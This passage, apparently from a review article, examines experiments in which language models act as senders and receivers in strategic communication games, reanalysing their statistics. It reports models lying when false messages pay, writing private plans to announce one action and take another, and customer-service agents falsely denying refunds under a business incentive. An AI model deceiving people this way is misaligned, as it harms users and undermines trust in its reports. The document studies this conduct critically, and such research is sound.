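The fitted lines give some indirect evidence that the models probably also added something to the state under the honesty prompt. The researchers used the same states with every prompt, so the intercept of the combined line is the average of the intercepts for the three prompts. At a bias of 0.12, that average was 0.130. If the models had reported the plain state under the honesty prompt, its intercept would have been zero, and the other two would have had to average about 0.195, well above the 0.12 that comes from reporting the state plus the bias.

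If the numbers were reports, the models misreported the state even after a reminder that honesty was important. Reading the numbers as recommendations removes the conflict with the reminder, which is a reason to prefer that reading. The honesty prompt also left out the receiver's payoff, so a model had to guess that the receiver wanted to match the state. A clearer test would ask for the value of the state in a full sentence, and a separate version would ask for a recommended action.

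### What vagueness would have cost

The study's main inference is that the models were more truthful than their payoffs warranted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues call equilibrium the strategic optimum and observe that the models never came close to it. This would be evidence that the models preferred honesty if being informative had reduced their payoffs. The table compares expected losses at a bias of 0.12.

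| Sender's messages | Receiver | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equilibrium intervals | Calibrated | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| The exact state | Calibrated or literal | 0 | 0.0144 |
| State plus b | Calibrated | 0 | 0.0144 |
| State plus b | Literal | 0.0132 | 0.0006 |

If the sender announces the state plus b, a calibrated receiver subtracts the bias and chooses the state itself, so the sender's loss is b². If the sender never announces a number above 1, the receiver cannot tell states above 0.88 apart, but this adds only about 0.0001 to each player's loss.

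A literal receiver overshoots the state by 0.12 whenever it is below 0.88, and by less above that point because her action cannot exceed 1. Her average loss is

b²(1 − b) + b³/3 = 0.0132

The sender gets exactly the action he wants in every state up to 0.88 and a lower action than he wants in states above that. His average loss is b³/3, or 0.0006. If he reported only the interval, his average loss would be more than 80 times as large, assuming that a literal receiver who hears "above 0.26" chooses the midpoint.

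The real messages were less regular than this, but the sender still did better than it would have in equilibrium. With the first four models at a bias of 0.12, the calibrated receiver's loss was 0.0103. Adding b² gives a sender's loss of about 0.025, half the equilibrium loss.

The result also does not depend on the size of the bias. Sobel notes that in a wide class of these games, before learning the state, the sender expects a higher payoff from a fully informed receiver than from any equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe full revelation as costly for a biased sender. It gives him a lower expected payoff than getting his ideal action every time, but a higher one than the equilibrium they use as a benchmark.

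Equilibrium doesn't have to maximise the sender's average payoff; it requires only that he have no reason to change his message once he knows the state. Even so, the inference fails. A sender facing a receiver who subtracts 0.12 gains by adding 0.24, so he is tempted to exaggerate more. Senders become vague only after receivers have learned to distrust exact numbers. The models sent isolated messages and received no replies, so they had no such distrust to respond to.

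The prompts also omitted that the receiver knew the bias and that every state was equally likely. A player needs both facts to work out the equilibrium. A receiver who doesn't know the bias has little reason to correct for it, so "state plus b" is then close to the sender's best message.

An interval could have earned the sender more than an exact number only if intervals had moved the receiver close to the sender's target and exact numbers had not, for example because she believed intervals but ignored exact numbers. Nothing in the prompts suggested such a receiver. Being less informative would therefore never have earned the models more, so their informativeness is not evidence of what they would do if it had.

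The literal receiver creates a different incentive. The sender loses 0.0144 by reporting the exact state to her, but only 0.0006 by adding the bias. If the numbers sent were statements of fact, this is the only place in the game where a false message benefited the sender, and on average the models sent it.

### Intervals on request

The models might have avoided intervals because they could not work them out. To test this, the researchers told each of the eight models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. At a bias of 0.04 there are four intervals, with boundaries at 0.010, 0.180 and 0.510, so a sender who sees 0.30 should say that the state is between 0.18 and 0.51. To find these boundaries, a model has to know or derive the rule that each interval is longer than the one before it by four times the bias. Dividing the range into four equal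 parts would give the wrong answer.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high by two. At a bias of 0.12, for example, they told the models that there were four. The formula for the first interval then gives

(1 − 2 × 0.12 × 4 × 3)/4 = −0.47

and no interval can have a negative length. The table shows how often each model named the true equilibrium interval for the state. The ranges cover the four positive biases.

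| Model | Told the correct number | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Each of the four older models | under 1% | 0% |

The reasoning models can construct equilibrium intervals, and some do so reliably. The older models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided the range into more intervals than the prompt specified and chose its own boundaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did not use the hint. These models had to reply without working through the problem first, so their failure may reflect that restriction more than a lack of knowledge of the theory.

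The control shows that the models' success depended on the number they were given and that merely mentioning intervals was not enough. With an impossible number, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 almost never fell back on the true equilibrium, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected the researchers with any frequency. No version of the experiment asked a model to find the number of intervals by itself, so the hint experiment does not show that the models can reach the equilibrium without being given the right number. The impossible number also made the reasoning models reason two to three times as long, and in two conditions the researchers collected fewer than 90 of the planned 200 messages. The missing messages were mostly for the last states in a randomly ordered list, so they are unlikely to have distorted the results much.

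Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can play the equilibrium but do not do so unprompted. The data support this for the reasoning models, although they needed to be told the number of intervals. This hint helps with the calculation, but it also signals that the researchers have intervals in mind. A model trained to follow instructions may therefore switch from numbers to intervals only to comply, without changing its strategy.

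The researchers also describe the missing propensity as a failure, but their own results count against that description. At a bias of 0.01, the hint led the reasoning models to report equilibrium intervals instead of revealing the state, and their losses rose. In theory, this change raises the sender's loss from 0.0001 to 0.0034. A sender that can work out the intervals but chooses not to use them is therefore acting in its own interest in this game.

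To test whether models would use vagueness for gain, experimenters need a game that rewards it. One candidate is the colour game that Lafky and colleagues gave to human players, because a sender in state Green who faces a literal receiver earns most by being vague. A model that named the colour instead would be more informative but earn 40 points less.

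## Language-model senders when a false message pays

The models in *Truthful AI Advisors* would not have earned more by revealing less. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave models a reason to mislead. In most of them, a model could gain if other players believed something false about what it had just done or was about to do.

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models, all now old. In each trial, a model secretly chose one of two actions and then wrote the other player a message in its own words. The prompts did not tell it to deceive anyone. Taylor and Bergen registered their plan in advance and ran 144 trials in each condition.

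The researchers varied the payoffs, the order of moves and whether the prompt included a reminder that lying is wrong. The payoffs came from simple two-player games. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, so a player who has gone after the stag wants the other to know it. In Nihilism, the players' choices don't affect what they earn. The order of moves determined whether the message could still influence the other player's choice.

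### A hidden move as the state

When the other player moves last, matching pennies is a version of the two-option deception game. The model chooses its move, which only it knows, and then writes a message to the receiver. Its move is therefore the state, and its message is cheap talk about that state. The two players' interests are directly opposed. The main difference from the human experiments is that the sender picks the state, whereas in those experiments chance or the experimenter picked it.

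If the model plays heads and tails equally often, the benchmark from the two-option game applies, and its messages carry no information only when half of them are false. A lower rate of false messages is therefore overcommunication. If 30 percent are false, for example, the messages remove about 12 percent of the receiver's uncertainty about the move.

The highest deception rates that Taylor and Bergen observed were roughly one half, so the most deceptive models were close to the equilibrium rate. The other models were more truthful than they would be in equilibrium.

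This reading depends on the model playing heads and tails equally often. A model that played heads 80 percent of the time and always said "heads" would send false messages only 20 percent of the time, but a receiver who knew its habits would learn nothing from its messages. Free-text messages that name no move, such as "Good luck!", also lower the share of false messages without revealing anything.

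Human senders lied at similar rates in Gneezy's and Sutter's experiments, but a lying rate of one half is not the equilibrium benchmark in those experiments because the receivers did not know the payoffs. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz's game is a closer match because both players knew that their interests conflicted. The most deceptive models resemble the subjects in that game who did not punish lies, and the other models resemble the subjects who did, who were more truthful.

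A sender may send false messages about half the time because it is deliberately keeping the receiver guessing, or because it has lost track of its own move and is naming a side at random. A sender that expects the receiver to take its messages literally does best by lying every time, so a rate near one half does not suggest that expectation.

### How the models responded

The table shows how many of the 18 models differed significantly in each of Taylor and Bergen's comparisons.

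| Comparison | Models that differed |
|---|---|
| More false messages in matching pennies than in Nihilism | 11 |
| More false messages in matching pennies than in Stag Hunt | 4 |
| Order of moves | 11 |
| Reminder that lying is wrong | 8 |

The comparison with Nihilism is the most useful because a false message earns nothing in that game, so false messages there must come from carelessness or another cause unrelated to payoff. Eleven models sent more false messages when a lie could win the game, which is good evidence that those models responded to the incentive.

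The comparison with Stag Hunt is much weaker. Taylor and Bergen's discussion gives the number of models as one, but their test results show four. Eighteen tests at the 5 percent level would produce about one significant result by chance. Stag Hunt may also be a poor baseline for honesty. In some versions, a player who has chosen to hunt a hare earns more if the other player hunts the stag, and so has a reason to lie.

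The models that showed no statistically significant response may still have responded slightly. With 144 trials in each of two conditions, rates near one half have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be significant.

Taylor and Bergen also found that models with higher scores on reasoning tests sent more false messages. Across 17 models, the rank correlation was 0.59. They describe it as significant, but the p-value they print is 0.12, which would not be. A quick calculation suggests a misprint. With 17 observations, the test statistic is

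t = 0.59 × sqrt(15/(1 − 0.59²)) = 2.83

and the p-value is about 0.013. A p-value of 0.12 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.39. Taylor and Bergen probably meant to print 0.012, in which case their claim of significance is correct.

Even so, the correlation could mean either that models that reason better are more willing to lie, or that they are just better at noticing when a lie would raise their payoff. A weak model that fails to notice will look honest. The test also treats the models as independent, although models from the same developer tend to share data and training methods.

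### False reports and broken promises

Taylor and Bergen's models described a move they had already made. In several later experiments, models announced what they would do, and the researchers counted a lie whenever the action differed from the announcement. A knowingly false report of a past move is a lie when it is made, but a broken promise is not necessarily one. A roofer who promises to start on Monday and arrives on Thursday may have lied, or he may have meant it and been delayed by rain.

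Under Sobel's definition, whether a message is a lie depends on what the sender believes the state to be. When a sender announces what it will do, the state is its intention at that moment. A broken promise therefore involves a lie only if the sender did not intend to keep it when making it. A sender can also lie about its intentions, then change its mind and do what it said.

Whether a player gains by breaking a promise depends on the game. Two of the six games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the difference. In Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, so she is $3.80 better off whatever the others order. If everyone does this, each ends up with $2,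 compared with $3 if everyone had ordered the cheap dish. Each diner benefits when the others order the cheap dish, so she has a reason to announce "cheap" whatever she plans to order, and the others have no reason to believe her.

In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice her own. If everyone promises 5 and believes the others, a player earns 5 by keeping her word and only 4 by dropping to an effort of 4, so promises can be credible. But if one player announces an effort of 2, the others do best to drop to 2 as well, and those who had promised 5 break their promises without having lied.

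### Promises the models did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, from April 2026, tested nine models in one-round games with groups of three, four or five. Each prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked for its actual choice. On average, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases.

The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write them, and used every possible announcement in turn so that all models would have the same opportunities to deviate. A player who ignored its announcement would therefore deviate from it half of the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, for an average of 66.7 percent over the six games.

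GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at exactly that rate, 50 percent in every two-option game and 83 percent in every six-option game. Its choices look like those of a player who picks what seems the best action and ignores what it supposedly said. The average across models was lower, so the announcements must have influenced some models. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, broke only 29 percent. It kept every announcement in Public Goods, a game in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pool and always earn more by paying nothing.

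Shi and colleagues argue that models that abandon assigned announcements would probably abandon their own too. This is doubtful, because a model that writes its own announcement can announce the action it will take. The study measures how much weight a model gives to a past statement attributed to it, and provides little evidence about whether the model would make a false statement itself.

When a model could gain by deviating without making the group worse off, it did so 73 percent of the time on average. When its gain came at the group's expense, it deviated 38 percent of the time on average, but this rate varied widely between models. In Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B took every opportunity to gain at the group's expense. Qwen3-30B took at most half of these opportunities in Diner's Dilemma and none in Public Goods.

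The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied more than 20,000 broken announcements. Most explanations showed little or no awareness that the action contradicted the announcement. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly optimising payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving. But they had prompted the models for only brief reasoning, and a model that had never made the announcement had little reason to discuss it.

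### Private plans and public announcements

In a second study by the same team, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then chose an action. The private plan made it possible to distinguish lies about intentions from changes of mind. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds, and after each round they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned.

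The share of broken announcements varied greatly between games, even for the same model.

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

These figures come from groups in which all five players were the same model. In the games where models broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches followed a private plan in which the model had written that it would announce one action and take another. These announcements were lies by Sobel's definition if the plans reflected what the models intended.

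In Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were in the plan. In this game, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player accepts a small one. A player who has offered to volunteer can gain by backing out after hearing someone else offer, so many of these breaches may have been reactions to the other players' announcements.

The procedure probably encouraged planned lies. In the first prompt, Shi and colleagues told the model to maximise its outcome and asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public. In later prompts, they reminded it of its private plan. They caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and that their rates should not be cited as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

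The group tested the procedure's influence in a third study, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues). Agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources in a simulated settlement and could write what they liked or say nothing. The prompts did not mention deception or strategy. In 61 to 93 percent of the rounds in which agents planned deception, they withheld information instead of sending a deceptive message. When a procedure requires an announcement every round, an agent with something to hide cannot stay silent, so it is more likely to say something false.

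Counts of broken announcements also combine very different behaviour. In Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke almost all of theirs. The GPT-5.2 players announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned $2 each. The Llama players announced expensive dishes, ordered cheap ones and earned $2.99. It is hard to see what the Llama players gained from the false announcement, since telling others that you will order an expensive dish gives them no reason to order a cheap one.

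### When lies stop working

Some models became more truthful over the ten rounds. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In Public Goods, both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 went from breaking nearly all their announcements to breaking fewer than one in ten. In Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 became less truthful, breaking 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and more than 30 percent by the fifth.

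Players sometimes became more honest without becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT players shared a table in Diner's Dilemma, about 90 percent of them began by announcing a cheap dish and ordering an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced expensive dishes. They ordered expensive dishes throughout, and their earnings stayed at $2. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Their lies had never changed what the others ordered, so they lost no money by telling the truth.

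A lone Llama player averaged $0.82 among four GPT players, who earned $2.37 each, and $0.02 among four Claude players, who earned $2.62 each. If the other four always order expensive dishes, a player earns $2 by doing the same and loses $1.80 by ordering a cheap dish. Under that assumption, Llama's averages imply that it ordered a cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT players and 52 percent with Claude players.

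Shi and colleagues think that Llama treated the other players' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. But when all the players were Llama, they ordered cheap dishes even when everyone had announced expensive ones, which is evidence against this explanation. Still, when the lone Llama player among GPT players spoke last, after hearing all four announcements, its average fell to $0.23. That implies it ordered cheaply in about 47 percent of rounds instead of 31 percent, so the announcements probably did influence it.

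### Gain, influence and reasoning ability

Most of the models Taylor and Bergen tested lied more when they could gain from it. The lack of such a gain may explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke so few announcements in Weakest Link, where a player whose announcement is believed has no reason to break it. Newer models also differ in how they respond to incentives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as customer-service agents. In one case, a customer was entitled to a refund on her card, but the company preferred to keep the money.

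This experiment concerned false reports, since what the customer was owed was already settled when the agent spoke. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and they scored only the cases it answered correctly, so a false denial was unlikely to be a mistake. When given a business incentive but no instruction to lie, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several of the eight areas tested, which ranged from airline refunds to debt collection.

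Deception can also occur without a conflict of interest. In the simulated settlement, 29 percent of messages were deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned and 22 percent were deceptive when the agents competed. Competing agents talked less and hoarded resources, so they had fewer occasions to say anything false. Most deception among the aligned agents was unplanned. The rate of deceptive messages can therefore be a poor measure of how strongly a model responds to a conflict of interest.

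A lie must also be able to influence the other player, so it gains nothing if that player has already moved or will ignore it. The order of moves affected 11 of Taylor and Bergen's models. The Claude and GPT diners also stopped lying after rounds in which their lies had no effect, though several other pairings of model and game showed no such change.

The evidence that reasoning ability increases lying is less consistent. Taylor and Bergen's correlation supports the claim, but in the April study GPT-5-mini broke slightly more announcements than the larger GPT-5, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without reasoning training, broke slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That study is a weak test, because better reasoning helps a model find the most profitable action whether or not it tends to lie.

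### Permission to lie

Experimenters can also raise the rate of false messages by saying that lying is allowed. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, did this in a game about war and shared resources. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents built up industry and armies, and could attack their neighbours to seize industrial capacity. Industry and armies used up a common biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The agents wrongly believed that they could restore it.

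In some versions, each agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. They found that 44 percent of declarations were false when agents had no permission to lie, and 65 percent were false when the prompt said that lying was allowed.

Bhandary and colleagues take the first figure as evidence that deception emerges spontaneously. But the declarations were about the future, and the researchers did not record what the agents intended at the time. By the next turn, the chosen target might have built up its army, or a weaker neighbour might have appeared. Some of the 44 percent may therefore have been changes of mind.

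The declarations may also have been quite informative. An agent had about five neighbours and could either name one of them or declare peace. If all six outcomes were equally likely, declarations unrelated to the agent's later action would be false 83 percent of the time. The outcomes were probably not equally likely, so 83 percent is only a rough benchmark for this game, but one half is clearly the wrong one.

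The increase from 44 to 65 percent is better evidence of deliberate lying, because agents could change plans in both conditions. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another, which rose from 17 to 34 percent of declarations. The other common type was the bluff, in which an agent threatened an attack and did not carry it out.

Only 0.4 to 2 percent of all declarations were promises of peace that the agent then broke by attacking, which the researchers interpret as a preference for evasion over betrayal. But this figure would also be low if agents rarely declared peace. The share of peace declarations that ended in an attack would be a better measure.

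Explicit permission to deceive also increased deception in the bidding experiments in *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents already deceived by default. It raised GPT-5's deception-density score for its messages from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not help agents win more bids. In the customer-service experiment, an explicit instruction to deny the customer's entitlement substantially increased deception for most models, including some that had rarely lied under the incentive alone.

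Permission to lie also changes what a false message means. In the war game, all 20 agents received the same prompt, so each had reason to expect that the others might lie. A false threat under those rules is closer to a bluff in poker than to a false report to a customer who has no idea the agent might be lying.

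## Language models as receivers

A receiver has to understand a message, allow for the sender's motive and decide whether to check the claim. The homeowner in the roofer example cannot check what she hears, but suppose she could pay a second inspector for the exact figure. At a bias of 0.12, the roofer reports only whether the worn share is below or above 0.26. If she knows only that the share lies in an interval of length L, her expected loss is L²/12, which is 0.0056 after the low report and 0.0456 after the high one. If the roofer's reports stay the same, an inspection that costs 0.02 is worth buying only after the high report.

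### Whether messages change what models do

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to messages that have no agreed meaning. Two copies of the same model played one of four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Before choosing an action, each copy saw ten numbers from the other. The researchers then tested whether a player's choice was statistically related to the most common number it had received. They repeated the test with four models, varying the game, the personalities assigned to the players and the number format.

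| Source of the numbers | Significant tests, one round | Significant tests, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A model told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| A model told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| A random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

About one test in twenty would be significant by chance, so the models' choices were related to numbers from other models but not to noise. Models told to send a message often repeated a payoff. In Snowdrift, a game in which two travellers must clear a blocked road, a GPT-4o player with a cooperative personality typically sent ten 3s, the payoff for sharing the work, while a selfish one typically sent ten 5s, the payoff for leaving the work to the other traveller.

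The second player saw the first player's numbers before writing its own, which weakens the test. If the first player sent 3s and the second copied them, the first player's choice could match the numbers it received even if the first player ignored them. Copying is also a response to a message, so the models probably did respond to each other, but the results do not show that they understood the numbers in the same way.

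In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, written messages in ordinary language raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o players from 0 to 14 percent. They lowered cooperation between selfish DeepSeek-V3 players to 33 percent, from 74 percent in the other conditions.

### Allowing for the speaker's motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models discount advice from people who profit from it. The models read recommendations from 16 speakers, who ranged from a stranger to a lover and stood to earn between $0 and $1,000 if the listener followed the advice. The researchers compared the models' opinions of the recommended option with those of a rational listener. This listener assumes that the speaker values an outcome at

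λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

where R_L is the listener's gain, R_S is the speaker's gain and λ measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. The rational listener therefore gives less weight to a recommendation when the speaker is less benevolent or has more to gain from making it.

The answers of models without reasoning training correlated above 0.78 with the rational listener's and above 0.9 with humans'. Reasoning models did worse, at 0.32 to 0.72 with the rational listener and 0.64 to 0.87 with humans. These correlations measure how well the models distinguished more trustworthy speakers from less trustworthy ones. A model that believed every speaker too much could still have a high correlation.

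The models did far worse with 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos. Their correlation with the rational listener fell below 0.2, partly because other details distracted them from the speaker's incentives. A prompt that drew attention to intentions and incentives improved the match substantially.

In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion, so they must judge accusations without knowing the accuser's motive. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages from 200 games played by language models. In each message, one player accused or suspected another. They then put 40 configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the position of a villager hearing such a message. Each model rated the accuser and the accused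 from −3 (villager) to +3 (wolf), read the message and reported how far its ratings had moved. The table shows the average change in the rating of the accused.

| Model's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf | Accuser is a wolf, models with at least 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

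The models weigh who is speaking, and the larger ones dismissed accusations from wolves they already distrusted. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models struggle to combine a message's content with trust in its source, partly because trusted wolves persuaded them as easily as trusted villagers did. But the models did not know which trusted players were wolves, and a receiver who trusts two speakers equally, and has no other reason to tell them apart, should respond to both the same way.

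Whether the models shifted too far depends on how reliable accusations are. Suppose half of villagers' accusations name a real wolf, and wolves never accuse each other. If the accuser is a villager with probability p, the accused is a wolf with probability p/2. An observer who had put that probability at one third should become more suspicious only if p is above two thirds. If p is one half, the observer should lower the estimate to one quarter. Yang and colleagues did not calculate such a benchmark, so the size of the shifts alone cannot show that the models trusted accusations too much.

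The models also became less suspicious of the accuser. After a direct accusation, the accuser's suspicion rating fell by an average of 0.51 for villagers and 0.34 for wolves. A wolf loses nothing by accusing someone, so an accusation is a sign of innocence only if villagers make accusations more often than wolves do. Models with at least 30 billion parameters lowered their rating of an accusing wolf by only 0.08.

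### Bad advice that models can recognise

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 practical tasks. The models had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that repaired a security flaw. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead them. The models were told that the suggestions came from an external adviser, but not whether it was trying to help.

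Without advice, the models solved about 71 percent of the tasks. The table shows how much each kind of adviser changed this rate on average, according to Robinson and colleagues.

| Protection against bad advice | Helpful adviser | Harmful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 31% |
| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 76% | 49% |
| Separate evaluation of the advice | 74% | 67% |

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave the harmful adviser's suggested actions an average rating of −0.47 and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but had little tendency to do so unless asked.

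Whether the models trusted the adviser too much depends on how many advisers are harmful. If a share g is helpful, unprotected models do better with advice than without it when

91g + 31(1 − g) > 71

which requires more than two thirds of advisers to be helpful. The models had no information about this share, so their trust was not necessarily irrational. Gneezy's human receivers, who also did not know the sender's interests, were in a similar position.

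The separate evaluation protects against bad advice mainly by ignoring most advice. It keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, λ, which starts at 0.5. If the advice differs from what the model would have done alone, the method follows it only when λ is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice. With the researchers' settings, a first piece of advice with a positive rating v raises the estimate to

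λ = 0.5 + v²/4

For a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time on its own, v must be above 0.89, far higher than the average rating for good advice. Two of the three kinds of task involve only one decision, so λ cannot rise further. If half of all advisers were helpful, models using this method would solve about 70 percent of tasks, roughly the same as with no adviser.

### MixTalk and the cost of checking

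*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduced MixTalk, a game in which the receiver can pay to check some of the sender's claims. The receiver could not do this in the experiments above. The sender knows the scores, from 0 to 4, of 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver can check half of these attributes, such as how complete a car's service record is, but not the other half, such as how comfortable the ride is. The sender benefits when the receiver's estimate is correct on some attributes and when it is high on others, and both players know which are which.

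The sender chooses which attributes to describe, with a deduction for each claim, and adds a short written statement. The receiver can make two to four checks in the small game and three to eight in the large one, and then estimates every attribute. It is scored on accuracy, with a deduction for its checks. Some checks are unreliable, but if a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender loses its reward and the receiver gets full marks for accuracy.

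Five models, all from 2025, played both roles. Every pairing of sender and receiver played 90 rounds at each game size. Mahmud and colleagues defined skepticism as the share of attributes, weighted by importance, on which the receiver's final estimate differed from the sender's claim. Paranoia counts only cases where the claim was true. The table gives the results for the small game.

| Model | Receiver's score | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Skepticism | Paranoia | Sender's score |
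|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The receivers were almost equally accurate, so their scores differed mainly because of what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini, the only model without reasoning training, was as accurate as GPT-5-mini but spent nearly four times as much. Overspending, rather than gullibility, reduced its score in the large game to 0.02, while the others scored between 0.40 and 0.57.

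About two fifths of the claims GPT-5-mini disbelieved were true, the highest share of any model, compared with about a quarter for Gemini and Grok and an eighth for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini may have made fewer such errors because it checked claims so often. These measures do not show whether a receiver disbelieved a claim because a check had refuted it or because the receiver suspected the sender's motive.

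Omissions made the language-model receivers only slightly more pessimistic in the small game. Jin, Luca and Martin's human receivers were too trusting of silence, but in their game a seller with a good product had every reason to prove its quality. Senders in MixTalk pay for each claim, so they may stay silent about a good attribute to save money. The language models' mild response was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

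### Good senders and weak receivers

Mahmud and colleagues told the senders to use persuasion to maximise their payoff. Kimi, the most successful sender in the small game, misstated both checkable and uncheckable attributes. This strategy worked less well in the large game, where receivers caught its lies more often and Grok overtook it. Gemini said little and did badly. GPT-4.1-mini left out about half of the information, weighted by importance, but its measured rate of false claims was zero in both games. In the small game it earned only 0.06 less than Kimi, so a sender could stay truthful and still earn almost as much by choosing what to leave out.

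The researchers conclude that models that are better senders tend to be worse receivers. Four of the five models fit this pattern, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both roles. From best to worst by their ratings over both games, the four are Grok, Kimi, GPT-5-mini and Gemini as senders, and Gemini, GPT-5-mini, Grok and Kimi as receivers. With only four models, rankings at least this close to opposite would occur by chance one time in six. The weaker receivers among the four lost points mostly by spending too much on checks, which is not obviously related to being persuasive.

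The best model for a role also depended on the opponent. In the small game, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver formed an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could have scored higher by switching to another of the five models. The large game had no such pair.

### Removing the checks

Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver to find out how checking affects honesty. In one version they removed the checks and made claims free, which turned the messages into cheap talk. The sender's false claims about both kinds of attribute increased sharply. The receiver became less accurate, more suspicious of true claims and more pessimistic about omissions.

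In another version, the receiver automatically learned the true value of any attribute the sender disclosed. False claims mostly disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavourable information. The receiver was most accurate in this version.

These changes are evidence that the sender responds to the risk of exposure, though only for one pair of models. Part of the increase in false claims may come from making claims free, which also gives the sender a reason to make more claims of every kind. The receiver's loss of accuracy may be partly an effect of the scoring. In the main tournament, subtracting the charge for checks from accuracy almost exactly reproduces the receivers' scores, so the accuracy figures appear to include the full marks for exposing a lie, which a receiver cannot earn if it cannot check anything.

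Mahmud and colleagues also tried to improve Grok as a receiver by giving it a summary of successful play. For every round, they identified the receiver that had scored highest against the same sender. They calculated how often these receivers had checked each attribute and how much they had spent. They added these figures and a spending limit to Grok's prompt. Grok's average score rose by 0.8 percent in the small game and 6.5 percent in the large one.

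The improvement came mainly from lower spending on checks, which fell by 19 percent in the large game without making Grok's estimates less accurate. The summary helped Grok decide what was worth checking, but did not help it judge the sender's motives. The test reused the senders' original messages, so it does not show whether the advantage would last once senders learned which claims Grok was likely to check.

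### Models in place of human receivers

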